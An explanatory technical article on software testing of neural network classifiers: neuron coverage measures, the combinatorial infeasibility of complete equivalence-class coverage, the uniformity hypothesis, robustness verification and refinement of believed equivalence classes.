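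Across 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four neuron coverage thresholds, the correlation between coverage and attack success was strongly positive in 2, more weakly positive in 21, negative in 33 and absent in 8. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same MNIST network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same two thresholds were slightly negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

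Harel-Canada and colleagues seem to overstate their findings when they conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Most of their correlations are weak, and the averages for each attack and threshold lie between −0.38 and 0.10. The average success rate did fall from 65 to 35 percent as they gave coverage more weight in the attack, but adding almost any second goal would make an attack less successful at its first. The numbers do support the claim that coverage is an unreliable guide, since its correlation with success is positive for some networks and attacks and negative for others.

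### What counts as a fault

So far, a fault has meant a misclassified image. Suppose two test sets are the same size. One contains 50 misclassified images, all of sevens with a bar through the stem, and the other contains 10, each showing a different kind of error. The first set is five times as good when measured by the share of errors, but a developer would learn more from the second.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore grouped misclassified images by their visual features and by how the network got them wrong, and counted each group as one fault. They used four data sets, five networks and only natural images. Coverage still had no correlation with the number of faults in a test set or with the diversity of its images.

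They propose measuring diversity directly. A separate network, trained on ImageNet, turns each image into a list of feature values, and these lists become the rows of a matrix V. The score is

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped and det is the determinant. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, so similar images give a small value. With only two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.36, and two identical images score 0. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that this score was positively correlated with the number of faults and far outperformed the coverage criteria, without any need to run the network under test. Some of its advantage may be built in, however, because the groups of errors also depend on image features. A test set that is spread out over the features will tend to fall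 into more of the groups.

A developer may also care more about repairing faults than finding them. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues, using four data sets and nine networks. They generated test images with a coverage-guided tool and separated those that raised coverage from those that left it unchanged. They then retrained the networks on one group or the other and measured the networks' quality, mainly by their robustness to adversarial examples. They found no significant difference between the two groups.

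Yang and colleagues also confirmed that attacks that use the network's gradients to find the pixel changes that raise the error fastest uncover more failures than coverage-guided tools. But retraining on the failures from one method did not fix those from the other, even when the coverage-guided tool was limited to the kind of small pixel changes that the attacks make. Coverage-guided tools may therefore be worth running for the different failures they find, even if the coverage score is a poor measure of a test set.

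### The case for coverage, and NLC

Defenders of coverage can object that these studies address the wrong question. A test set of only adversarial examples has a very high share of errors but leaves ordinary driving untested, while a set that covers everything will consist mostly of images that the network gets right. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* and conclude that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. Testers widely use ordinary code coverage, although Harel-Canada and colleagues note that it may not correlate with defect detection either.

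This is a good objection to counting the share of errors, but it is weaker against Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who counted distinct kinds of fault and also looked at diversity. If a score tracks neither, it is hard to say what a tester gains from raising it.

Another defence is that the idea is sound and the early measures were crude. They cut continuous outputs into "on" and "off" or into sections, and most of them looked at each neuron separately. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which does neither. It starts from the variance of a neuron's output over the test set, which is the average squared distance from its mean. For every pair of neurons in a layer it also takes the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and near zero if they are unrelated. The score for a layer of m neurons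 is

layer score = (sum of all variances and covariances, ignoring minus signs) / m²

and NLC is the sum over all layers. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. There is no threshold to choose and no number of sections.

Kim and colleagues describe how Yuan and colleagues tested it. They fixed in advance how several test sets ought to rank, and checked which criteria agreed:

- The 10,000 original test images should score higher than sets of 10,000 or even 100,000 images made by adding random noise to just 100 of them.
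- Adversarial examples that fool the network should score higher than the original test set.
- The original test set should score higher than 1,000 of its images after an adversarial change too weak to alter the network's answers.

Many older criteria passed the second test, but only NLC passed the third. The others scored the 1,000 altered images higher than the 10,000 originals, although the alterations had caused no errors. This fits the evidence from the different attacks that the older criteria respond to unusual images rather than to errors. Yuan and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a search for new test images, and reported that NLC did better overall than the others.

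Kim and colleagues accept the design of the search experiment but not the rankings. They argue that images an attack has pushed towards the border between two labels may be good tests even if the network's answer has not changed yet. To check, they made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by planting mistakes that developers typically make, and counted how many each test set exposed. The original images exposed 44 and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to prove that the altered images are better, but it makes it hard to maintain that they must rank lower.

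### Why a coverage score must never fall

Kim and colleagues' more basic objection is that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it.

Suppose a tester has covered 18 of the brake's 24 equivalence classes, or 75 percent. The next test either covers a new class, which raises coverage to 19/24, or repeats an old one, which leaves it at 18/24. Coverage cannot fall, because a new test does not undo earlier ones. If it could fall, a tester who had just reached a target of 75 percent might drop below it by running one more test, and could reach it again by deleting that test, even if the test had shown that the brake fails on ice.

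Monotonicity requires that if test set Y contains every test in X, the coverage of Y must be at least as high as the coverage of X. All the measures that count covered items (neurons, sections, pairs or patterns) meet this requirement automatically. Averages such as accuracy don't, because adding an image can lower them. This is fine for accuracy, which measures how well the network performs rather than how much of the testing is finished.

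Variance is also an average, so adding tests can lower it. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set scores over a third lower, even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem, so they update the score only when a new test raises it. But the score then depends on the order in which the tester runs the tests. In the example, if the tests at 10 and −10 run first, the score reaches 100 and the tests at 5 and −5 leave it there. If the tests at 5 and −5 run first, the score starts at 25 and the tests at 10 and −10 raise it only to 62.5.

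The effect is smaller on real data, but not negligible. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for three networks on each of two data sets. The lowest NLC score was 0.8 to 4.2 percent below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5 to 10.4 percent below it on ImageNet. Differences of that size could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test sets.

NLC has no maximum either, so a tester cannot turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it can still be useful for comparing test sets or guiding a search. They suggest that later measures might be both continuous and monotonic, for instance by tracking the volume that the outputs have filled so far, though this could take a lot of computation and be hard to read as a percentage.

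The geometric diversity score of Aghababaeyan and colleagues isn't monotonic either. In the example with two features, adding any third image lowers the score to 0, because three rows of two numbers cannot span a three-dimensional volume. This isn't a problem when all the test sets have the same size and there are enough features, but it means the score can't measure completeness.

### Language models

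*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neuron coverage criteria and their weaknesses both carry over from image classifiers to transformer language models. The researchers tested seven criteria on models such as BERT, T5 and LLaMA, the largest of which has 7 billion weights and is small by current standards. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that caused errors or 5,000 that did not. The texts that caused errors added only about 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless ones. For models of the LLaMA type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and by 21.6 without them. The criteria were better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 classification cases, they correctly ranked a set of real texts above both equally large and larger sets made by lightly altering a few of those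 texts. Aghababaeyan and colleagues got a less favourable result for images, perhaps because the text sets differed much more than natural test sets usually do. NLC did worst on this test, and the score from its original version fell for every model and task in the main comparison when texts that caused errors were added.

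## Why one test for every class of images is infeasible

Testers can also divide the images by what they show rather than by neurons, using conditions such as weather, time of day and type of road. A cell is a combination of one value from each condition, such as snow, night and motorway. If every cell counts as an equivalence class, a few dozen conditions are enough to make a complete test set infeasible.

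### Counting the cells

Cheng and colleagues proved this in 2018 for conditions that all have the same number of values, and Cheng and Yan extended the proof in 2021 to conditions with different numbers. It takes three steps:

1. Take n conditions with at least S values each, and suppose that every combination of values can occur. There are then at least S^n cells.
2. Each image has exactly one value for every condition, so it falls into exactly one cell.
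3. N images therefore cover at most N cells, and covering all the cells takes at least S^n images.

Each additional two-valued condition doubles the number of cells, so ten more multiply it by 1,024. The times in the table are for a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second.

| Conditions | Cells, two values each | Time | Cells, three values each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 59,049 | 1 minute |
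| 20 | 1.05 million | 17 minutes | 3.5 billion | 40 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days | 206 trillion | 6,500 years |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 35,700 years | 7.2 × 10^23 | 23 trillion years |

The fifty two-valued conditions that Cheng and Yan consider give 2^50 cells. A million computers, each testing 1,000 images a second, could test one image per cell in 13 days, so computing power alone does not rule out a complete test. With 60 conditions, though, the same computers would need more than 36 years. The bigger problem is that every cell first needs a labelled image. Even with fifty conditions, a person who checked one label a second without a break would take 35.7 million years.

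S^n is also a minimum, because one image per cell is enough only if the uniformity hypothesis holds. The proof does not depend on neural networks. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe the combinations of inputs to conventional embedded systems, too, as "almost impossible to test".

The argument depends on a realistic description having dozens of conditions, and ISO 34503, a standard for describing operational design domains, suggests that it does. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of the standard, including entries for junctions, lanes, road surface, wind, rain, fog and connectivity. A description for a pedestrian detector also needs conditions for the people in the picture, such as their height, clothing and distance from the car.

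For driverless trains, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a railway track as a list of parts, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. If there are four length classes and four curvature classes, each part has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 variants, and a track of ten parts has 32^10, or about 10^15, even without signals or clouds. But a camera may see only the nearest parts, and three parts have only 32,768 variants. The count therefore depends heavily on how much of the scene the tester thinks could affect the classifier's answer.

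By definition, a photograph can fill only one cell. If the condition "road user" lists pedestrians and cyclists as separate values, a picture with one of each seems to fit both, so the tester has to add the value "both" or split the condition into two yes-or-no conditions. Either change increases the number of cells. An image can count towards several items only if the items combine fewer values than a cell does, as pairs of values do, and covering all the pairs is a weaker goal than covering all the cells.

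### Dividing the pixels into boxes

A tester who worries that the experts have left out an important condition can divide up the pixel values instead, but these have far more combinations to cover. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, put the number of colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels at more than 10^6,000,000. A camera could capture only some of these, but they cite a "very conservative" estimate of at least 10^400. If 10^400 images were spread over 2^50 cells, one test per cell would have to represent about 10^385 images on average.

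In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska worked out how small a class must be for one test to be enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes their method as dividing the input space into hyper-rectangles and testing one image in each. A hyper-rectangle is a box with one dimension for every pixel value. For two-pixel images, it is an ordinary rectangle, such as the images whose first pixel has a brightness between 0.2 and 0.3 and whose second pixel has a brightness between 0.5 and 0.6.

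Wicker and colleagues start from one image and ask whether a small change could alter its label. They lay a grid over the images around it, so that each pixel value may differ from the original by 0, τ, 2τ and so on, up or down, within a limit. Each grid image sits at the centre of a box of width τ. Now make two assumptions:

- If no pixel value changes by more than c, the network's confidence in its label changes by at most h × c. (Common image classifiers all have such a limit, called a Lipschitz constant.)
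- At every grid image, the confidence would have to change by at least ℓ before the label changed.

No image in a box differs from the centre by more than τ/2 in any pixel, so the confidence changes by at most h × τ/2 within the box. The label is therefore the same throughout the box if

τ ≤ 2ℓ / h

The uniformity hypothesis is then a proven fact about each box and no longer an assumption. (Wicker and colleagues state their theorem for the sum of all the pixel changes. With that measure of distance the regions around the grid images leave gaps, so the version here uses the largest single change.)

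There are a huge number of boxes this small. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, h is 10 and ℓ is 0.2. Then τ can be at most 0.04, so each pixel's range splits into 25 sections, and the 28 by 28 images fill 25^784 boxes, or about 10^1096. Even dividing each pixel's range into just dark and light makes 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

The search around a single image is smaller but still too large to finish. Wicker and colleagues estimate roughly 1000^20 states, or 10^60, for images as small as MNIST digits and 50,000^100, or about 10^470, for ImageNet photographs. Their program therefore tries the most promising changes first and stops after a set time. This is a good way to find errors. On 1,000 dashboard pictures, it changed the answer of a prize-winning traffic light classifier by altering, on average, fewer than five of the 37,632 pixel values. But if a search stops early without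 finding an error, the tester knows nothing about the part of the search space it did not reach.

### Cells that no image can fill

The counting proof assumes that every combination of values can occur, but on real roads and railways some cannot. Snow does not fall at 25 °C, and Wiesbrock points out that high-speed lines have no tight curves. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore calls for testing only admissible combinations.

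Some rules exclude more cells than others. A rule that forbids one combination of two binary conditions removes a quarter of all cells. If fifty binary conditions formed 25 pairs with one such rule each, the rules would remove more than 99.9 percent of the cells, but 3^25, or about 847 billion, would remain, which is still far too many to test.

Conditions that depend strongly on each other can reduce the number of cells much further. Fifty conditions of the form "more than 1 mm of rain an hour", "more than 2 mm", and so on up to 50 leave only 51 cells, because rain that exceeds one threshold also exceeds all the lower ones. The number of cells therefore grows exponentially only if the conditions vary more or less freely, and Cheng and colleagues do assume that they are "largely independent". Weather, road type and pedestrians' clothing are not fully independent, but they are much closer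 to that assumption than to the rain example.

Leaving out the impossible cells also makes coverage harder to calculate, because the tester needs to know how many cells remain. Consider three yes-or-no conditions: whether snow is falling, whether it is warmer than 20 °C, and whether the car is in a tunnel. They make eight cells. A rule against snow in warm weather removes two, and so does a rule against falling snow in tunnels. But the cell with snow, warmth and a tunnel breaks both rules, so together they remove three cells and leave five. With more rules, counting this way requires a correction for every pair of rules that overlap, then for every triple, and so on, so the calculation for forty rules can need about 1.1 trillion terms.

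Cleverer methods exist, but Cheng and colleagues proved that calculating the exact coverage is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, where any proposed solution is quick to check. A standard example is model counting, which means counting the ways to set a logical formula's variables to true or false so that the whole formula is true. When every condition has two values, the expert's rules are a formula of this kind and each permitted cell is one solution. A fast method for counting permitted cells would therefore count the solutions of any formula, which would make every other problem in #P quick to solve. Nobody knows such a method, just as nobody knows a fast method for NP-hard problems.

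However, the proof concerns the worst case. Model-counting programs can often count the solutions of formulas with hundreds of variables. A tester can also estimate the share of combinations that obey the rules by drawing combinations at random, which works well unless the share is tiny. Not knowing the denominator is therefore mostly an inconvenience. Even the tester in the example with 25 rules, who knows the exact number of cells, cannot fill all 847 billion.

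### Cells that almost never occur

Many cells are so rare that a tester may want to skip them. Suppose each of fifty independent conditions has a usual value and an unusual one, and the unusual value turns up in one image in 100. The cells with at most two unusual values number 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276, and together they contain 98.6 percent of all images. Almost any company could test those. Skipping rare cells quickly becomes less helpful as unusual values become more common. If each turns up in one image in ten, a tester needs the 655 million most common cells to cover 94 percent of the images.

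In a car, even the missing 1.4 percent matters. A camera that takes ten images a second would record about 500 images an hour from the untested cells. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure per 100 million driving hours. A single misclassified image usually does not make a vehicle fail, because the next image or another sensor may correct it. But the vehicle stays within the limit only if no more than one in 50 billion images from the untested cells leads to a failure, and the tester has no evidence about any of these cells. Skipping them may be a sensible use of a budget, but the test set is then complete only for common situations.

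Collecting the rare images on the road would take a very long time. Under the same assumptions, with each unusual value appearing in one image in 100, a particular cell with five unusual values turns up once in about 16 billion images. One car would have to drive nonstop for 50 years to see it, though a fleet of 1,000 cars would need only 18 days. For a cell with ten unusual values, one car would need about 470 billion years.

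### Simulated images

A simulator can render a rare scene on demand and supply the label, because it has a record of every object in the scene. In 2018 Cheng and colleagues wrote that making images to match a given scenario was largely semi-automatic and took "huge human efforts", but this has since become much easier.

Someone still has to check the results. A simulator may report a pedestrian whom thick fog or a parked van hides completely, and a classifier that misses her has not made a fixable mistake. If the lighting or textures look wrong, the network may fail on the simulated scene and succeed on the real one, or the other way round. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for measuring coverage in simulated driving, therefore records validity, among other properties, for each scenario so that testers can tell whether the outcome counts as evidence. Spot checks help, but checking only one in a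 million of 2^50 images, at one a second, would still take a person 36 years.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses a simulator to build scenes of a car's interior from a list of features, each with a set of possible values. Because the features are numerous and constrain each other, the paper rejects exhaustive exploration as inefficient and uses an optimisation method to choose which scenes to try.

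### Fewer and coarser conditions

The easiest way to reach 100 percent coverage is to define fewer cells. A tester who can pay for ten million checked images can cover every cell of 23 two-valued conditions, or of 14 three-valued ones. A budget a thousand times larger adds only ten more two-valued conditions, so dropping a condition is much cheaper than paying to cover it. Merging values also reduces the number of cells: twelve conditions make 244 million cells with five values each, but only 4,096 with two. Each cell then holds a wider mix of images, so testing one image gives less evidence about the others in its cell.

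Wiesbrock instead recommends dividing images into classes as finely as possible. Cats, for example, can be spotted, striped, plain, black or dark grey, and could be subdivided much further. This is feasible because Wiesbrock's method draws test cases at random, according to how often they occur, and does not require one for every class.

Some test sets for image classifiers can therefore be complete. With ten two-valued conditions, and probably with twenty, a tester can include an image for every cell that can occur. It is infeasible to include one for every cell when several dozen conditions vary more or less freely, or one for every box when the boxes are small enough to guarantee a single label in each.

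## Whether inputs in the same class really behave alike

A tester with ten two-valued conditions can test an image from each of the 1,024 cells and truthfully report 100 percent coverage. The results extend to untested images only if the uniformity hypothesis holds, meaning that the network handles all images in a cell alike. If the network finds the car in one picture of a snowy motorway at night, for example, the tester assumes it would find the car in every such picture. Testing theorists were examining this assumption in the 1970s, decades before anyone applied it to image classifiers.

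### What a passed test proves

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that testing can reveal the bugs in a program but can never show that there are none. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that it can, provided that the rule for choosing tests has two properties. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe them as follows:

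- Reliability: if the program passes one test set that follows the rule, it passes every test set that follows the rule.
- Validity: if the program contains an error, at least one test set that follows the rule can reveal it.

To prove this, suppose a program passes a test set that follows the rule but still contains an error. Validity means that another test set following the rule reveals the error, and reliability means that the program passes that one too, which is a contradiction.

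The rule "one test from every equivalence class" is always valid, because every input belongs to some class and the tester could have picked it. The rule is also reliable if the uniformity hypothesis holds. Passing a complete test set with uniform classes would therefore prove the program correct.

Zhu and colleagues report that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties. They also report Weyuker and Ostrand's objection that, for any given program, every rule has at least one of the two. For example, a rule that tests the brake only at 3 km/h gives the same result every time, so it is reliable even if the brake fails at all other speeds. In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), Weyuker and Ostrand proposed looking at individual classes instead. A revealing subdomain is a class in which either all inputs make the program fail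 or none do, which is what "uniform" means here.

Inputs can always be divided into uniform classes, and a few can be enough. For example, sorting all camera images by whether there is a vehicle ahead and whether the network reports one gives four classes. The network is right on every image in two of them and wrong on every image in the other two. It is correct if the two wrong classes are empty, but testing cannot establish that they are. A tester who finds no missed vehicle in 10,000 images still does not know whether such an image exists. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, prove this in general and conclude that perfect classes amount to a proof of correctness, in which tests play no part. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* uses uniform classes as a theoretical model, but assumes that the tester does not know in advance which of them contain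 errors.

Hamlet and Taylor also studied more realistic classes by extending a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos. In the original, a program's inputs fall into 25 classes. For each class, there is a 2 percent chance that the program fails on nearly every input; otherwise, it fails on fewer than 5 percent. Testing one input per class is more likely to find a failure than testing 25 random inputs, but testing 32 random inputs is about as effective. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the failure rates and the number of classes, random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as testing by class. Making the classes more uniform changed little. Testing by class had a clear advantage only when failures were concentrated in some classes and it sampled those classes more heavily than random testing did.

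Hamlet and Taylor took their title from a calculation about passed tests. Suppose a program passes one test in each of 100 classes. If the classes are uniform, the program's failure rate is zero. If they are not, the tests give about as much confidence as 100 random ones. A program that fails on one input in 25 has a 0.96^100, or 1.7 percent, chance of passing 100 random tests, so the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 25, but not that it is much lower. For 99 percent confidence that it is below one in a million, the program would have to pass about 4.6 million random tests. Hamlet and Taylor still consider classes essential for finding bugs, particularly rare and catastrophic ones that random tests would miss.

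### Images that look the same

Adversarial examples show that the cells of an image classifier are not uniform. A person sees the same weather, road and pedestrian in two pictures that differ by a few brightness levels per pixel, so both pictures belong to the same cell. If the network gets one right and the other wrong, the uniformity hypothesis is false for that cell. Adding more conditions does not help, because the two pictures will agree on any condition that people can judge by eye.

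Developers can reduce the problem with adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, selected four of the best ImageNet classifiers trained in this way. Their accuracy ranged from 71.0 to 79.7 percent on 1,000 unaltered photographs, but from only 42.2 to 62.3 percent when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of the full range. Of the photographs that the most robust network had classified correctly, the attack produced a misclassified neighbour for 22 percent, compared with 41 percent for the least robust network.

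The results are similar for small photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network drops from 93.6 to 75.3 percent when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks for this size of attack are also less accurate on unaltered images, scoring on average about 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

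The uniformity hypothesis also fails for ordinary images, so a tester cannot save it by excluding adversarial examples on the grounds that cameras do not produce them by accident. A cell is uniform only if the network gets all of its images right or all of them wrong. A network with 99 percent accuracy in a cell does not meet this condition, yet it will pass a single random test there 99 times out of 100.

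A network may also divide up images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each labeled differently by a pair of robust classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to generate the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while the participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The images were deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones.

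Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore weaken the hypothesis for machine-learned systems, requiring only that every test in a class have the same probability of failure. A classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so for a single image this probability is either 0 or 1. The weaker hypothesis presumably means that nothing the tester knows about an image, beyond its class, makes failure more or less likely. The tester then learns very little about the class from one test. They calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5 percent, give or take half a percentage point, requires at least 9,326 tests for a single class, of which no more than 513 may fail. For 1,024 cells that would be 9.5 million tests, and they do not propose testing every class so thoroughly.

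### Verified local robustness

The result of a single test applies to other images in one case, when the network is locally robust at the tested image. This means that, for some limit ε, the network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values all differ from the original's by at most ε. An attack can disprove local robustness by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove robustness. To prove it, a verification program has to show that no image within the limit gets a different label.

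For a ReLU network, the program can turn the task into a list of linear inequalities, as in the search for a given activation pattern. Here the pattern is not fixed in advance, so each neuron also gets a variable that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Mixed-integer linear programming can then search for an image within the limit that receives a different label. If it proves that no such image exists, and a person has checked the label of the original, one test settles the result for the entire neighbourhood.

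Verification is an active field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered programs that year, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. But in the test of four ImageNet classifiers with a limit of 4/255, no program, however fast, could verify the correct label for more than 42 to 62 percent of the photographs. For the rest, either an attack had already found a counterexample or the network had mislabelled the original.

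The neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with a cell. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, a limit of four brightness levels leaves at most 9 values for each pixel, so one proof covers up to 9^784, or about 10^748, images, far more than any test set could contain. But as with the boxes of Wicker and colleagues, it would take far too many neighbourhoods to cover all possible images. Nearly all the images in a neighbourhood are the same picture with faint noise. A new picture falls outside the neighbourhood if the sun comes out and every pixel gets five levels brighter, and usually if the car ahead moves one pixel to the left.

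### Believed equivalence

Cheng and Yan accept that nobody can prove the cells of a real system uniform. They propose that experts state which inputs they believe to be equivalent and keep to this belief until a test contradicts it. The tester first chooses an evaluation function, which assigns a result to each test, such as "right" or "wrong". A network then demonstrates believed equivalence on a test set if, for any two tests a and b in the set,

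a and b in the same cell → result(a) = result(b)

The paper's example is a detector for vehicles in front of a car. Its test images are grouped by two conditions, time (day or night) and front vehicle (present or absent), which make four cells. Nine test images fall into these cells in groups of two, two, three and two. The network demonstrates believed equivalence if, within each group, it gets the same result for every image.

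The definition requires all tests in a cell to have the same result, but that result can be wrong. A detector that misses every vehicle at night therefore satisfies it. A cell with only one test satisfies it automatically, so a complete test set with one image per cell can never reveal that the experts were wrong. Even several tests per cell can miss a contradiction. If the network fails on 1 percent of the images in a cell, two random tests will have the same result 98 percent of the time, and it takes 69 tests to have an even chance of finding a contradiction.

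Suppose a new daytime image shows a white trailer truck in heavy snow, and the detector misses it. The detector classified all the earlier daytime images with a vehicle correctly, so its results within this class are no longer consistent. Cheng and Yan describe two ways to repair this inconsistency.

If the network is at fault, the developers change it until the new image gives the same result as the others in its cell. Retraining alters the weights and could change the result of any earlier test, so they have to run the old tests again.

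If the network is working as intended, the classes are too coarse and the experts refine them. They can make a cut, which splits one value of a condition into two, for example by dividing "vehicle present" into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours. Or they can add a new condition, such as whether it is snowing. A cut works only if it separates the new image from the tests it contradicts, whereas a new condition always works because Cheng and Yan define it so that all the old tests have one value and the new image has the other.

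Saying that a detector works as intended when it misses a truck may seem odd, but presumably nobody expected a camera to pick out a white truck in heavy snow. Refining the classes doesn't change the detector, which still misses the truck. Someone has to act on the new class, perhaps by excluding heavy snow from the operational design domain. Refinement could also be used to explain away every failure by giving it its own class, since a new condition can always separate one image from the rest.

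### How refinement undoes full coverage

Before the truck appeared, the tests covered all four cells, or 100 percent. Adding the condition "snow" makes eight cells. The old images fill the four without snow and the truck image fills a fifth cell, so coverage falls to 5/8, or 62.5 percent. The tester knows more about the detector after the extra test, but the earlier claim of completeness no longer holds.

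Pairwise coverage is less affected, because it requires only that every pair of values from two different conditions occur in some test. The three conditions have 12 such pairs, and the tests cover all but "snow and night" and "snow and no vehicle". One picture of an empty road on a snowy night would cover both.

The general case works in the same way. Suppose there are m old conditions with S values each, and only the new image shows snow. Snow has to occur together with every value of every old condition, which makes m × S pairs. The new image covers m of these, one per condition, and leaves m × (S − 1). Each further test can also cover one missing pair per condition, so S − 1 tests are enough, as long as the necessary combinations can occur. With fifty two-valued conditions, a single test that takes the opposite value to the new image in all fifty restores pairwise coverage. Restoring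 full cell coverage would take another 2^50 − 1 tests. (A cut has the same effect on pairwise coverage if only the new image has the new value.)

Cheng and Yan give an upper bound for groups of any size k, where k is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. As printed, the number of extra tests is at most

C(m, k − 1) × S^k

A direct count gives a smaller number. One of the k values is already fixed, since it is the new one. The tester can choose the other k − 1 conditions in C(m, k − 1) ways, and each choice has S^(k − 1) combinations of values, so the bound should be

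C(m, k − 1) × S^(k − 1)

The printed bound is valid but too large by a factor of S, which looks like a mistake. For pairs of fifty two-valued conditions, it gives 200 tests, while the direct count gives 100 and only one test is necessary.

The tests added to restore coverage cannot check whether inputs in the same class behave alike, because they fall into classes that were empty before and so have no earlier results to compare with.

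### Lane keeping and cruise control

When a network's inputs are a few numbers instead of an image, a program can refine the cells. Each input becomes a condition whose values are intervals. At first every input has a single interval, so there is only one cell. When two tests in the same cell give different results, the program splits one of the intervals at a point between the two tests.

To keep the new class from being just one point, Cheng and Yan would ideally verify local robustness around the new test, but they found this too hard to compute for state-of-the-art networks. Their program instead moves in fixed steps from the new test towards its nearest neighbours among the earlier ones and records where the result changes. The shortest distance to a change determines where to cut. This checks only a few directions, so later tests may force further cuts.

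One experiment applied the method to a network that keeps a car in its lane. The network takes six numbers (lateral velocity, yaw rate, lateral deviation, relative yaw angle, previous steering angle and a measured disturbance) and returns a steering angle. The evaluation function sorts this angle into five ranges, from strong left to strong right. Two inputs behave alike if their steering angles fall in the same range, whether or not they should. A contradiction in this experiment is not a fault, since a car ought to steer differently in different situations.

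The last column shows what coverage would be if every test fell into a different cell.

| Tests | Intervals per input | Cells | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 31, 17, 13, 11, 6, 2 | 904,332 | 1.1% |
| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | 6.9 million | 0.6% |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11.7 million | 0.7% |

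The tester starts with full coverage from one test, but ends with 80,000 tests that cover at most 0.7 percent of the 11.7 million cells. Some of these cells may be impossible, such as those that combine a sharp turn with values that occur only on a straight course, so coverage of the possible cells could be higher.

Cheng and Yan observe that the number of cuts grows slowly after 40,000 tests, and they attribute this to most new tests agreeing with earlier ones. The program made 57 cuts during the first 1,000 tests and only nine during the last 40,000. This is encouraging, but a test also counts as consistent if it falls into an empty cell, and at the end over 99 percent of the cells are empty. Cheng and Yan do not report how many of the later tests shared a cell with an earlier one. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the classes have become uniform or just too small for two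 tests to fall into the same one.

The final division also depends on the order in which the program tries the inputs. It normally starts with lateral velocity, which is why that input has the most intervals. When Cheng and Yan reversed the order, the first 1,000 tests produced 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3 intervals, or 15,552 cells instead of 50,960. Both divisions fit the same network, so neither can be called its true set of equivalence classes.

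In the second experiment, a network for adaptive cruise control set the car's acceleration. Two of its five inputs were fixed, and the program divided the other three (the car's own speed, its distance from the car ahead and their relative speed) into intervals. After 10,000 tests there were 307, 70 and 5 intervals, which make 107,450 cells, so the tests had covered at most 9.3 percent of the cells. The program was still splitting intervals, mostly those for the car's own speed and the distance.

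Neither network processes images, which have far too many pixels to divide this way. For an image classifier, people would have to propose the cuts, using terms they can recognise in a picture, such as "white" or "snow".

### Few classes or uniform classes

A tester needs few classes to make a complete test set, and each test represents its whole class only if the inputs in that class behave alike. The four classes of right and wrong detections meet both requirements, but the tester has to run the network to know which class an image belongs to. When the tester sorts images before running the network, making the classes more uniform usually requires more of them.

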